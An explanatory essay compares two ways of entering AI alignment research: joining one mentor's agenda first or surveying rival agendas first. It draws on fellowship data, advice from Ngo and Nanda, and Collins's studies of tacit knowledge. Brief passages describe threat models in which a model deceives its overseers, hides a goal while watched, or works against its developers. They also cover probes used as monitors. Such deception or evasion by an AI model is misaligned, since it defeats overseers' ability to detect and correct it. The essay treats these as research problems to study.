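# Joining one alignment agenda first, or surveying the field first

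## How people enter alignment research and what the choice is

AI alignment research is the attempt to build AI systems that do what their developers and users intend, even once the systems are more capable than the people checking their work. It is part of technical AI safety, which Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) takes to mean technical work against large unintended harms from future AI systems. BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that runs introductory courses, estimates that only a few thousand people are working to make AI go well.

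Anyone who wants to enter alignment research has to decide how to form a view of the field. They can join an experienced researcher's line of work and learn by doing it, or study several competing lines of work before committing to any. The decision matters more because alignment researchers disagree about what the problem is.

### Agendas and what they assume

An *agenda* is a line of research with its own account of the problem, methods, and reasons to think the work will help. A *theory of change* spells out those reasons as a chain of steps by which the research would make AI safer.

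Interpretability researchers, for example, use a neural network's internal activity to work out what it is computing. They assume that a system's internals can reveal that it is deceiving its overseers, even if its behaviour does not.

According to *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt (2025)* (2025), scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI systems when judging their work directly is impossible or impractical. One proposal is debate, in which AI systems argue before a judge. It rests on the assumption that a true claim is ultimately easier to argue for convincingly than a false one.

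Agent foundations is closer to mathematics and philosophy. Its researchers want exact definitions of terms like "agent", "goal" and "optimisation", because they assume the field lacks the right concepts and that engineering will go wrong without them.

These are different views of what stands in the way. Critics of agent foundations usually complain that it has not yet produced a way to make a real model more aligned, and *A Field Map of Alignment Approaches* (2026), a survey on a personal blog, treats this complaint as fair. Defenders of agent foundations reply that theory takes a long time to produce useful results, and that if the concepts are wrong, all the experimental work will repeat the mistake. A newcomer can't settle this dispute by looking up which side is right.

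An agenda also rests on more assumptions than its name suggests, even when it sounds like a tool that anyone could use. Steering, for example, means editing a language model's internal activity while it runs, to change its behaviour without retraining. The theory of change in Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Inference-time* (2025) includes around ten assumptions, among them that progress will be fairly smooth, that models learn roughly human concepts, and that deceiving people will be hard for a model without practice. This is Arb's reconstruction, and many people who work on steering would probably accept only some of these assumptions.

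Agendas are also spread unevenly over the problems. Arb matched them against a list of core difficulties, and Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) lists 24 agendas that address the difficulty of specifying human values and 6 that address corrigibility, the property of accepting correction or shutdown. Which difficulty a newcomer learns about first therefore depends a good deal on the agenda they meet first.

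Newcomers to alignment research hope to acquire *research taste*, the ability to judge which questions and approaches are worth pursuing before the results are in. Employers seem to want more of it. Anthropic opened a residency for senior people from other fields in November 2026 because, it said, the ability to frame an agenda and "judge what is worth doing" is increasingly what matters most as models improve.

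### The usual path in 2026

Most people start with a course. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* is free and takes 30 hours, spread over six days or six weeks. Participants read, write, and discuss the material online in groups of about eight. The next step is a small project, such as BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Project*, a short sprint meant mainly for graduates of the course. People who have never trained a language model or examined its internals often also do ARENA, a programming bootcamp of four to five weeks whose materials are public.

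Newcomers then join a *fellowship*, a funded programme, usually lasting a few months, in which they do research under a *mentor*. The mentor is an established researcher who guides the project and typically meets them once a week. The best-known fellowship is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), based in Berkeley and London. Its applicants first choose broad tracks such as "Empirical" or "Theory" and then apply to *streams*. A stream is a group of fellows who work with one mentor or mentor team on what MATS's *Autumn 2026* calls "a research agenda". So applicants have to pick an agenda, or at least a shortlist, before the research begins.

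The main programme lasts 10 to 12 weeks. Fellows who do well can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and after that they look for a job at an AI company, a government institute or a non-profit. MATS now also offers a residency of 6 to 24 months for experienced researchers who want to pursue their own agenda.

In practice, many people need several part-time fellowships before a full-time one accepts them, and the median move into the field takes a year or more, according to *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, a 2026 LessWrong post. The post puts the acceptance rate for MATS in summer 2026 at about 5%. SPAR, which is part-time, remote and unpaid, took about 20% of those who applied to three to five of its projects. The post also suggests, on anecdotal evidence, that the median person who gets into a full-time fellowship already has a first-author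 paper at a top machine-learning conference or the equivalent. MATS says it welcomes people with no machine-learning experience. Both can be true, but a newcomer should probably plan around the post's estimate.

The programmes have grown quickly. In the announcement for its summer 2026 cohort, MATS counted 446 fellows and more than 100 mentors over four years. By August 2026 it reported 631 alumni. Part of that rise may come from a change in whom MATS counts, since it gave a figure of "over 500 researchers" while applications for the same summer cohort were still open. Cohort sizes are easier to compare. MATS had 98 fellows and 57 mentors in *Summer 2025*, and announced 120 fellows and 100 mentors for summer 2026. It also moved to three cohorts a year.

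Anthropic's four-month fellowship has taken more than 200 people since early 2025, and over 35% of past fellows went on to work full-time at Anthropic. SPAR offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026. BlueDot has trained over 10,000 people since 2022.

It is harder to say how many of them end up in the field. MATS reports that 75% of those who graduated before 2026 work in AI safety or security, but they had already passed a highly selective admissions process, and many would have entered the field anyway. BlueDot advertises that 25% of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months. For 10,000 people that would be 2,500, but its course page refers to "100s" now working on making AI go well. Perhaps the figures differ because far fewer people graduate than enrol.

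### Two routes, and three decisions inside them

A newcomer to alignment research can take the *apprentice-first* route, joining one mentor's or organisation's agenda early and forming their judgment through work on it, or the *survey-first* route, studying several rival agendas before committing to work on one.

Nobody follows either approach strictly. Even someone eager to join an agenda right away has to read enough to decide where to apply. Pranjal Garg, who has spent months applying to AI safety programmes, describes going through mentor pages "project after project" and guessing at the theory of change behind each. Garg (2026) calls fellowship projects "more like a bet than a menu" in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*.

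The labels also combine three decisions a newcomer can make separately: whether to read or do research first, how long to stay on the first agenda, and how much of it to believe.

The order of reading and doing is the most visible of these. But people can survey the field by doing a short project in each of several agendas, and they can read for months within a single agenda. Some streams mix the two. In MATS's Anthropic stream, researchers pitch projects at the start, and fellows get about a week to try them out before stating their preferences, so they do a small survey of that stream's projects after admission.

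A 12-week MATS fellowship usually leads to a much longer stay. About 75% of fellows continue into the extension, and MATS estimates that the extension makes up about 60% of all the time fellows spend in the programme. Someone who joins a stream for the summer and then extends will be there for nine to fifteen months in total, often with the same mentor.

A fellow can work on an agenda without sharing its assumptions, but some streams allow this more than others. In one MATS stream, on benchmarks for defensive cybersecurity, the mentors set the project direction and leave the tactics to the fellow, who could do the job well while doubting that it matters much. That would be harder in Abram Demski's agent foundations stream, because Demski wants people who can tell which assumptions and theorems are useful. Arthur Conmy's interpretability stream falls somewhere in between. Conmy says it helps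 if applicants are motivated to make interpretability useful.

Advice to "just join a team" covers only what to do first, not how long to stay or whether to believe in the team's agenda. A newcomer could follow it by working on a mentor's experiments for three months while privately doubting the agenda, or for five years while believing in it.

### Six months of savings, spent twice

Suppose a software engineer named Ruth leaves her job at the start of January 2027 with enough savings to live on for 26 weeks. The fellowship calendar constrains her immediately. MATS opens applications on 17 December for its summer 2027 cohort, which runs from 1 June to 20 August. If the other dates are the same as in 2026, applications to both MATS and SPAR close in mid-January, MATS sends offers between mid-March and early April, and SPAR runs from mid-February to mid-May.

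On either route she takes the six-day course first and then applies to MATS, which takes many hours. One applicant in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) received no offer after spending 22 hours on the application: 4 on the general form, 13 on questions for particular streams, 2 on a coding test and 3 on a work test.

If Ruth joins one agenda first, she picks interpretability because she liked the course session on it. If she surveys the field first, she covers the three agendas above and AI control. Researchers in AI control assume that a model may be working against its developers and look for ways to get useful work out of it safely.

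| Weeks | Apprentice-first | Survey-first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Introductory course | Introductory course |
| 2 | Applies to MATS and to four SPAR projects, all in interpretability | Applies to MATS, in two tracks |
| 3–4 | ARENA exercises on how language models work | Reads interpretability and its critics |
| 5–6 | ARENA exercises on interpretability | Reads scalable oversight and its critics |
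| 7–8 | SPAR project starts; repeats her mentor's last experiment | Reads AI control and its critics |
| 9–10 | Runs her first experiment, which shows nothing | Reads agent foundations and its critics |
| 11–14 | Her mentor suggests a different measurement, and it works | Repeats one small published experiment in oversight and one in control |
| 15–16 | Checks whether the result holds on a second model | Writes out what each agenda assumes, and chooses oversight |
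| 17–19 | Drafts a paper; the project ends | Does a 30-hour project on debate |
| 20–21 | Posts the paper | Posts the project and writes to possible mentors |
| 22–26 | Starts MATS if it made her an offer; if not, applies for autumn | Starts MATS if it made her an offer; if not, applies for autumn |

By week 21 the apprentice has spent up to 260 hours on one problem, since SPAR's *Research program for AI risks* lets mentees commit between 5 and 20 hours a week. She has a paper, and a mentor who has watched her work and could serve as one of the two references MATS asks for. She has predicted the results of experiments and often been wrong, which is practice that reading doesn't provide. She knows little about agent foundations beyond what the course covered. If someone asked her why interpretability deserves her next two years, she would mostly give her mentor's answer. She could have spent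 half of every week reading about the rival agendas, but she kept running more experiments instead.

The surveyor can say what four agendas assume and what their critics object to most, and she has her own reason for choosing oversight. Her research record consists of two repeated experiments and a 30-hour project, and no senior researcher knows her work. She doesn't know yet whether the agenda that looked best when she read about it will still look best after two months of failed experiments, or whether she is good at it.

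The MATS calendar suits neither the apprentice nor the surveyor. Applicants choose their streams between late January and March, when the apprentice is only a few weeks into her project and the surveyor may have read two of the four agendas.

The two plans depend on luck at different points. The apprentice needs someone to accept her in January. At SPAR's acceptance rate of about 20%, she has a four in five chance of reaching week 7 without a mentor, and would then have to carry on alone or find another programme. The surveyor doesn't need to be accepted anywhere until the spring, but fewer programmes are taking applications by then, because application windows are short and, as Larkin (2026) notes in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, programmes open them only once or twice a year.

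If MATS turns her down for the summer, Ruth has the same money problem on both routes. Her savings run out in early July, and an autumn cohort following the 2026 dates would start at the end of September. She would need to cover about twelve weeks with paid work or a grant such as BlueDot Impact's career transition grants, which start at $20,000.

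## The case for joining one agenda first

People who tell newcomers to join an agenda early usually see research as a craft, learned by practising alongside someone who is already good at it. They think the judgment needed to compare agendas comes from that practice, so someone who surveys the field first is trying to use a skill they don't have yet.

### Find a mentor, pick up the concepts on the way

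Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, made this case in career advice he published in 2023. He calls alignment "mentorship-constrained", meaning that the field has too few people who can teach newcomers to do research. He therefore advises anyone without much research experience to make finding the best possible mentor their main priority.

Ngo considers the choice of mentor more important than the choice of agenda. He thought most of the best researchers and mentors weren't yet working on alignment, so a newcomer might learn most in a lab that works on something else. But he said the mentor should be excited about supervising some alignment-relevant research, because a PhD is long and he expected powerful AI soon.

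Ngo wants every alignment researcher to learn the field's main ideas eventually, but he puts experimental skill first for most people who have already chosen alignment research and don't have a machine-learning background. He says first-year undergraduate mathematics is enough to start, because deep learning is a much shallower field than physics or mathematics, though people from those fields tend to assume they need a long grounding in theory. He thinks juniors who would rather do "conceptual research" should assume it is useless until it turns into code or theorems, and that they will have to do that part themselves.

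Ngo also thinks that, for most pairs of AI safety jobs, the difference between a great fit and a mediocre one affects a person's impact much more than the other differences between the jobs. If he's right, a newcomer who spends months reading to compare agendas is studying the less important factor, because reading reveals little about whether they would be good at the work. Ngo presents this as his opinion and gives no data.

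Ngo gives similar advice on AI governance, the study of how governments and companies should manage AI. He says newcomers should pick one topic and try to become the expert on it. He lists about two dozen topics that he thought had no such expert, including how to detect data centres and how to make tamper-evident logs on AI chips. He thinks someone with no background could plausibly advance one of these within six months. From there they can move to neighbouring topics, and eventually they will know enough to do "strategy research" on the big questions. He says it is a bad plan to start with those questions.

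If alignment is short of mentors, most people who follow Ngo's advice won't find one, and the low acceptance rates at MATS and SPAR suggest that they don't. Ngo acknowledges that people occasionally do great work without a mentor, but suggests that anyone who tries should stick to research with fast feedback.

### Two months to the first serious project

Neel Nanda has set out week by week what joining one agenda first could look like. He leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind and has mentored about 50 junior researchers. His guide for newcomers to interpretability, last updated in September 2025, mostly assumes that readers have no mentor yet. He tells them to learn the bare minimum and then learn the rest by doing research, because a project shows them which gaps in their knowledge matter.

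Nanda advises newcomers to spend at most a month on the basics, then move on whether or not they feel ready. In that month they code a small language model from scratch, work through selected ARENA exercises, and learn a few techniques well enough to program them. In one exercise, they collect 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones and record the model's average internal activity on each set. They then add the difference between the two averages to the model's activity while it writes, and check whether its answers become more cheerful. They should also read at least one paper closely and skim most of the others. Nanda warns academics in particular against reading for months before they write any code.

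A newcomer spends the next two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each, which don't need to be important or even new yet. A typical project extends a published result. For example, researchers have found that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls whether it refuses a request, and a newcomer could check whether this holds in a newer model. Someone who has learned nothing for two hours should try another approach, and after two or three dead ends they can drop the problem. When a project ends, they spend at least an hour working out what went wrong.

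The next stage is a series of sprints, each lasting one or two weeks. After each sprint, the newcomer decides whether to continue, and Nanda's default is to stop unless the project looks truly promising. Newcomers start practising coming up with their own ideas only at this stage. They also start publishing, partly because public work is the best credential for finding a mentor or a job.

For Ruth, the engineer with 26 weeks of savings, the first two stages would take up to eight weeks. She would have time for 9 to 18 sprints in the other 18 weeks, and would abandon most of them. So Nanda's plan involves a lot of exploring, nearly all of it within interpretability.

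### Fast skills first, and someone else's taste meanwhile

Nanda sorts research skills into four groups, ordered by how long it takes to find out whether you used the skill well. The table lists the groups, with a rough calculation of how many attempts at each would fit into a 12-week fellowship if you did nothing else.

| Feedback arrives within | Skills | Attempts in 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | Writing and debugging experiments; interpreting a single result | 120, at half a day each |
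| Days | Understanding the concepts; exploring without getting stuck; writing up | 30, at two days each |
| Weeks | Choosing the next experiment; knowing when to drop a project; recognising a bad idea without trying it | 6, at two weeks each |
| Months | Coming up with good research ideas | About 1, at three months each |

People learn by seeing the results of their attempts, so they improve quickly at the skills in the top row and very slowly at the one in the bottom row. *A model of research skill*, a post based on interviews with researchers, similarly suggests that feedback in research as a whole seems to be worse than in programming or start-ups, which makes research harder to learn.

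Choosing an agenda belongs with the slow skills at the bottom of the table, or below them. A newcomer who surveys the field first therefore starts with the decision they have practiced least. Nanda advises newcomers to "cheat" on the slow skills at first, by extending someone else's paper or taking a problem from a mentor.

A mentor also helps a researcher learn faster the skills that are slow to develop. In *My Research Process*, a 2025 series of posts, Nanda compares a researcher's intuition to a neural network that starts out badly calibrated and needs training data. A researcher working alone gets one data point each time a project succeeds or fails, which may take months. A mentor can say within a minute whether an idea is promising. Nanda calls this "supervised data", the machine-learning term for examples labelled with the right answer.

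To learn the most from a mentor, apprentices should predict the mentor's answer before they ask a question, and find out why when the prediction is wrong. They should also restate the mentor's reasoning in their own words until the mentor agrees with the summary. Nanda suggests that they also score ideas out of ten before seeing the mentor's scores, then discuss the large gaps. He credits Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, with inspiring these exercises. The first exercise in Olah's *Research Taste Exercises* is to have a respected mentor rate a list of ideas. Olah admits that this feedback is generally worse than the feedback from carrying out an idea, but a researcher can get orders of magnitude more of it.

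This is a good argument for having a mentor but a weaker one for choosing an agenda early, because Nanda's numbers come from a field that suits them. He calls interpretability unusually easy to learn alone, with short feedback loops and modest computing needs. Agent foundations offers no feedback as fast as a new plot every few minutes. Someone entering that field can still rely on a mentor's research taste, but a month of basics followed by two-day projects probably wouldn't get them very far.

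### A weekend project

In a comment under the guide, a recent graduate about to work on AI safety full-time asked Nanda whether to spend hours, days or weeks exploring agendas before learning the basics of one. The graduate worried that everything afterwards would depend on the choice.

Nanda replied that he is a big fan of exploring, but that one of the best ways to explore is to try some of the basics. Many applicants to his MATS stream who are new to interpretability spend a weekend on a small project. He expects this to teach them much more about whether they want to do interpretability than "a bunch of paper reading, thinking, etc." He also considers it valuable to know the key recent papers in each subfield, but thinks the trap is to spend all one's time looking for the optimal thing to do and never start. One reader recognised this trap and described following links from one article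 to the next, each time persuaded to do something different.

He made an exception. If someone's priority isn't fit but "thinking deeply about theories of change", trying things out is less helpful.

*So you want to work on technical AI safety*, a post by a researcher at the organisation Timaeus, gives similar advice on preparation. It says that spending three to six months just "upskilling" is often inefficient, because there are small open problems a newcomer could start on within half an hour. Newcomers will find out what they need to learn when they get stuck, and will have a project to show employers.

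It's hard to object to trying an agenda for a weekend, and a newcomer could try four agendas in four weekends. But this test favours agendas whose work fits into a weekend. A newcomer who tries interpretability will probably have a graph by Sunday evening. If they try agent foundations the following weekend, they may have only half a page of confused definitions, which could mean that they are a bad fit or that progress there is normally this slow. People who choose by what felt productive will tend to choose agendas that give quick results. Nanda himself says that scalable oversight and AI control seem neglected compared with interpretability, and encourages readers who care about safety to look at them.

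### What a mentor passes on that a paper doesn't

All this assumes that a mentor can teach things that a diligent reader couldn't get from the mentor's papers. The classic argument for that comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist turned philosopher, who used the term *tacit knowledge* for what skilled people know but can't fully put into words. He thought that research depends on it from the start. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966), he wrote that "no rules can account for the way a good idea is found" for an inquiry.

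If there are no rules to write down, newcomers have to learn by watching. In a passage reprinted in Veritas Journal's *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority*, Polanyi describes an apprentice who imitates a master and unconsciously picks up the rules of the art, including some the master doesn't know. But Polanyi adds that "to learn by example is to submit to authority," and that only someone who surrenders to the imitation uncritically, at least to that extent, can absorb the hidden rules.

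The sociologist Harry Collins gave a detailed example in *The TEA Set* (1974). A Canadian defence laboratory built a new kind of gas laser, the TEA laser, and announced it in early 1970. Someone who had already built one could build another in a few days if it was the simpler version. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built or were building one, and interviewed people at all of them. He later visited the North American laboratories that had supplied the know-how.

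Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and much had been published. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, phone calls or an exchange of staff. Even then, the first attempt often failed and they had to go back. Two people told Collins that they had tried and failed to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser.

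Some of this was secrecy. One scientist said he always told the truth, "but not the whole truth". Often, though, the experts didn't know what mattered. A researcher at the Canadian laboratory noticed that another group's laser worked because of its transformer's inductance, which people had thought insignificant. He noticed this only because of his previous experience.

Collins's later paper on a different experiment, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), sorts what scientists pass to each other in person into five kinds. Each has a rough equivalent in an alignment stream, though the examples on the right are illustrations, not Collins's own.

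| What personal contact passes on | In an alignment stream |
|---|---|
| Things the expert hides, or that a journal has no room for | The six versions of an experiment that failed before the published one |
| Things the expert doesn't think to mention, and the learner doesn't know to ask | Always reading the raw data before trusting an average |
| Things people have to point at | What a suspicious graph looks like |
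| Things the expert does without realising that they matter | A habit of trying the cheapest test first |
| Things people do without knowing how, as when they speak their native language | The feeling that an idea is dull |

In a 2021 Q&A with Physics Today, Collins compared the process to immersion, saying that "science is more about learning a language or culture" than about passing on separate bits of information.

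Collins warned that his laser builders weren't typical of science, because he had picked a new, experimental field where tacit knowledge would be easy to see. Alignment is also new, and much of it is experimental, so his findings may carry over. But interpretability researchers can publish their code, data and models, which is much more than a laser builder could put in an article, and Nanda has posted recordings of himself doing research. A newcomer can pick up some of the craft from these without meeting him, though they won't get advice on when to give up on their own experiment.

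A bigger difference is that laboratories found out whether they had misunderstood something when they switched the laser on. An apprentice in alignment gets that kind of check on single experiments, but no experiment shows within a fellowship whether the whole agenda will make advanced AI safer. So the apprentice may be efficiently learning to do work that doesn't help.

### When the mentor is wrong

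Nanda concedes that "many mentors are not actually great researchers" and may have bad taste, or taste that doesn't suit interpretability. He says that what to do about it is "kind of up to you", which is not much help, because people need some research taste already to recognise when a mentor's is bad.

The Timaeus researcher describes the same problem from the newcomer's side. Experts in AI safety disagree and can all sound convincing. Whatever objection a newcomer raises, the expert has probably heard it dozens of times and has a ready answer that makes it sound naive. The researcher sensibly recommends starting out sceptical of everybody, but that doesn't help a newcomer choose between two mentors.

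The apprentice-first side has a partial answer. A mentor with poor taste in problems can still teach an apprentice to debug code and test a hypothesis properly, and the apprentice can check those lessons against results. Nanda's ordering puts these skills first anyway. The mentor's poor taste does its damage later, when the apprentice is learning the slow skills and has little to go on except the mentor's opinion.

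Suppose a mentor's rating of an idea is the sum of its real worth, a random error, and a constant bonus for ideas that fit the mentor's own agenda. If the apprentice collects ratings on 100 ideas, the random errors average out to about a tenth of their original size, but the bonus doesn't shrink. An apprentice who becomes very good at predicting this mentor has therefore learned the mentor's bias along with the mentor's taste. Ratings from a second mentor with a different agenda would expose some of the bias, and so would seeing ideas succeed or fail.

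Collins's laser builders had a similar problem, because close contact with an expert passed on false beliefs as easily as true ones. One laboratory passed on a set of equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. Another laboratory took this seriously and could not overcome the difficulties. A second British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that the needless precision wasted perhaps six months and £2,000.

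Personal contact also produces trust, sometimes well before the evidence does. The experiment in Collins's later study measured how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating after someone sets it ringing. For 20 years, a Moscow group had reported extraordinarily high values that nobody in the West could reproduce. In 1998 physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian colleague then spent a week in Glasgow. The Glasgow physicists still had no high measurement, but they were convinced that the Russians were right. They stayed convinced even after three weeks of failure with a Russian crystal, which their colleague then admitted wasn't as good as he had said. In June 1999, with the Russian back in Glasgow and a different crystal, they got a high value.

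The Glasgow physicists' trust turned out to be justified, but their risk was also fairly low. Collins explains that mistakes in this experiment nearly always make the value too low, so a high reading is hard to get by accident. In interpretability, by contrast, Nanda tells newcomers that the more exciting a result is, the more likely it is to be false. An apprentice in that field who trusts a mentor's results because the mentor is careful and impressive takes a larger risk than the physicists did.

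Nanda and Polanyi also want different things from the apprentice. Nanda's apprentice predicts, asks for reasons and argues about the gaps. That should catch many of the mentor's errors, at least those the mentor can put into words. But if Polanyi is right, the apprentice and mentor never discuss some of what the apprentice absorbs, because neither knows it is there.

### Conviction comes early

Apprentices also tend to be overconfident. Nanda says people generally feel sure about research ideas "far before they reach the level of having correct intuitions". He often mentors people who start out much too attached to flawed ideas and don't take criticism well.

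He recommends letting them fail. They write down why they expect an idea to work, pursue it, and compare the prediction with what happened. Doing this once or twice is a good experience, especially in a project that lasts only a few days. Some overconfidence even helps, since it gets people through the messy early part of a project and produces more results to learn from.

People who favour joining one agenda first have a fair reply to those who prefer to read first. A reader can become just as convinced of an idea as an apprentice can, and reading alone will rarely prove them wrong. An apprentice who sees three favourite ideas fail in a month at least learns how far to trust their own enthusiasm.

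The remedy works for ideas that can fail quickly. The belief that interpretability will let people catch a deceptive AI can survive any number of failed experiments, since each failure may only mean that the method was wrong. Nanda says that interpretability has had several fads, each popular for a year or so before researchers found its limits, and that newcomers often work on old ones without realising. He counts some of his own papers among these fads, and he has since changed his mind about the field's main aim. A newcomer who copied his taste two years earlier would have adopted his old aim too.

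### Which agenda to join

Someone persuaded by this advice still has to decide where to apply. The people who give it help with that partly by offering their own surveys of the field. Ngo names three kinds of alignment research he finds most promising (scalable oversight, interpretability and theory) and three lines of work he thinks newcomers overrate. Nanda lists the directions he would like people to build on. A reader who follows either of them still relies on someone else's survey, and Ngo's is more than three years old.

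Ngo does ask for some independent thought. He says that most research fails, including whole research directions, so people should look hard for the core intuition behind a direction and notice if mathematics or a complicated algorithm is hiding the lack of one. A newcomer who surveys the field first is trying to make much the same judgment, and Ngo doesn't say how a beginner can make it.

The Timaeus researcher argues that the choice matters less than newcomers fear, because the agendas support one another. Governance gains time first, evaluations and AI control gain more, and interpretability may then work for a while as other solutions mature. No agenda is likely to be both complete and fast enough to succeed without the others, so none is "the most impactful". The researcher advises newcomers to pick something that looks remotely sensible and that they might enjoy, and to keep thinking.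 They can switch if their original reasons turn out to be wrong, and switching is easier after a first job.

That is reassuring, but the argument shows only that the field needs several agendas, not that each of them needs the next newcomer equally or that every current agenda belongs in the relay. The argument also depends heavily on the claim that moving is easy, and the post gives no evidence for it.

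In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nanda also said that the field still needs people who can set new agendas, and that a PhD is often a better place to learn this than an industry team. He said that PhD students can work on whatever they want, and that being "thrown into the wilderness" for a while can be one of the best ways to learn. Nanda has no PhD and is generally sceptical of them, so this concession probably deserves some weight. The close guidance that makes an apprentice productive within three months may give them little practice at working out what to do on their own.

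The graduate who wrote to Nanda asked about choosing an agenda and got a good answer about fit. A weekend or even a year of interpretability would show them whether they enjoy the work and do it well. But they would also have to learn something about AI control and scalable oversight to find out whether interpretability is likely to catch a deceptive model before either of those makes that unnecessary.

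## The case for surveying the field first

People who favour surveying think newcomers should know where the rival agendas conflict before they spend a year or more on one. Two people who argue for joining an agenda early have also done work that supports this view. Richard Ngo designed the curriculum of the best-known survey course in 2021, two years before he told newcomers to find a mentor first. Neel Nanda spent several months early in his career trying to work out what alignment researchers were doing and why, and found it confusing. In *An Introduction to the AI Alignment Landscape*, a draft he later abandoned, he wrote that comparing the different approaches was the best way he had found to understand the field.

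### A productive year on the wrong agenda

How much a researcher contributes depends on how good they are at the work and whether the work would help if it succeeded. Suppose Ruth, the software engineer, would get twice as much done on agenda A as on agenda B, but A's assumptions have a 5% chance of being true and B's have a 20% chance. Her expected contribution is proportional to 2 × 0.05 = 0.10 on A and 1 × 0.20 = 0.20 on B. She should choose B, even though she would see with every month of practice that she is better at A.

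Ngo, who thinks fit usually matters more, would probably dispute the numbers. He would be right if all the serious agendas had similar odds of success. The surveyor thinks the odds vary more, because the agendas contradict one another. Agent foundations researchers, for instance, doubt the concepts behind most experimental work, but their own theoretical work is slow and will probably come too late if dangerous systems are only a few years away. Both sides are guessing, because nobody has measured how much the agendas differ in promise.

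An apprentice also has trouble seeing what an agenda takes for granted, because nobody around them argues about it. Nanda writes in a draft that interpretability often rests on an implicit assumption that people can understand a neural network at all. A newcomer to interpretability is more likely to notice this assumption after reading about AI control, whose researchers plan for the case where nobody can tell whether a model is working against them.

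Experts disagree about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, so asking one of them doesn't settle the question. Nanda cites a survey in which AI researchers rated five possible accounts. Individual opinions were often polarised, but on average the researchers found the five about equally plausible. A newcomer who adopts their first mentor's view is therefore choosing one of several that equally qualified people reject.

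That survey is also a problem for people who want to survey the field first. If experts who have spent years on the question can't agree, a beginner is unlikely to find the answer in a few weeks of reading. It is more defensible to claim that beginners only need to know which assumption they are relying on, so that they notice if it starts to look false. Spending 30 hours on a course to learn that seems reasonable when joining a stream and staying for the extension takes nine to fifteen months.

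### Comparing agendas by what has to be true

The basic method is to ask the same four questions about each agenda: what threat it addresses, what has to be true for it to work, what evidence would show that this is false, and how far the work has progressed. The table gives the answers for interpretability and debate (the scalable oversight proposal), both of which Ruth would meet early in her survey.

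| | Interpretability | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Threat addressed | A model behaves well while people are watching and pursues another goal later | A model knows more than its overseers, who end up rewarding convincing falsehoods |
| Key assumption | People can understand a network's internals well enough, and soon enough, to catch this | The debaters are evenly matched, and true claims are easier to argue for than false ones |
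| Evidence that would refute it | Someone trains a model to hide a goal, and teams with full access to its internals keep failing to find it | The debaters get stronger, the judge stays the same, and the judge picks the wrong side more often |
| Present state | Researchers can read some properties of a conversation from a model's internal activity | Researchers mostly test it on questions whose answers they already know |

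The third row is the hardest to fill in and probably the most useful. For debate, it describes an experiment that researchers can run now with a weak judge. For interpretability, the surveyor should add a date by which they would expect success. Without one, they could always blame a failure on the method and never change their mind.

The last row needs care because a good result may provide little evidence about the key assumption. In a project published by BlueDot Impact, Ivan Wiryadi studied *probes*, simple detectors that other researchers had trained to spot high-stakes conversations from a model's internal activity. Wiryadi translated the test conversations into Indonesian, a language absent from the probes' training data. On one model, their average score fell only from 0.905 to 0.896, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores fell by 6% to 13% between the artificial training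 data and more natural conversations, and Wiryadi considers this drop the more pressing concern.

This is encouraging for people who want to use probes as monitors. But the stakes of a conversation are usually visible in its text, and the model has no obvious reason to hide them. Ruth would still not know whether a probe can detect a goal that a model is hiding.

She might then ask whether an agenda needs all of its assumptions to be true. Arb's reconstruction of the case for steering contains around ten. If the work helps only when all ten are true, and each has an independent 90% chance, the chance that it helps is at most 35%. At 80% each, it is at most 11%. But some agendas have several separate reasons for them, any one of which would be enough. If three independent reasons each have a 20% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 49%.

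Nanda puts interpretability in this second group, which he calls "robustly good approaches". He says they are less vulnerable to a single weak point, but that the reasoning behind them is less rigorous and harder to analyse. So someone surveying the field shouldn't simply count assumptions and pick the agenda with the fewest, because that would favour agendas whose supporters had never written theirs down.

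Comparing two agendas also mainly shows where they differ. Interpretability and debate both depend on developers having time to run the checks and being willing to act on a bad result. Ruth could fill in both columns without noticing this. A third column for AI governance would make this shared dependence obvious, since much of governance is about whether companies will do those things.

### Courses, a textbook and a yearly review

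The first survey course, AGI Safety Fundamentals, came out of a Cambridge reading group that was losing newcomers. They couldn't follow the discussions of technical papers, and the regulars kept explaining the same ideas. Ngo's curriculum gave everyone a common starting point. By late 2021 a single round had about 150 participants and 25 facilitators.

Participants met weekly in groups of four to six people with similar backgrounds. Before each meeting they did the readings and one of two exercises, then discussed them with a facilitator for an hour and a half. The first half of the course covered the arguments for worrying about advanced AI, and the second covered proposed solutions, with original papers on debate and on several ways of learning from human feedback. The course ended with a project because the designers wanted people to practise contributing to the field as well as discussing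 it.

| Version | Reading and discussion | Approaches covered | Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 8 weeks | Learning from people, breaking tasks into parts, debate, interpretability, agent foundations, governance | Several weeks at the end |
| 2023 | 8 weeks, about 4 hours a week | Two units on scalable oversight; one each on interpretability, governance and agent foundations | 4 weeks |
| 2024 | About 8 weeks, half of them introductory | Mostly experimental agendas, including scalable oversight and interpretability | 4 to 5 weeks |
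| 2026 | 30 hours, over 6 days or 6 weeks | Safer training, evaluations, interpretability, scalable oversight, control | A separate course |

BlueDot Impact took the course over in 2022, and the designers have since moved most of the practical work out of the survey and into what follows it. BlueDot Impact's *Modular AI safety courses proposal* gives some of their reasons. Long courses discouraged people from applying and gave them more time to drop out. People who took both the alignment and the governance course repeated much of the introduction. Some people who already worked on AI safety stayed away because they didn't want to do a project. The proposal suggested offering the introduction, the core material and the project separately, though staff worried that fewer people would then do a project.

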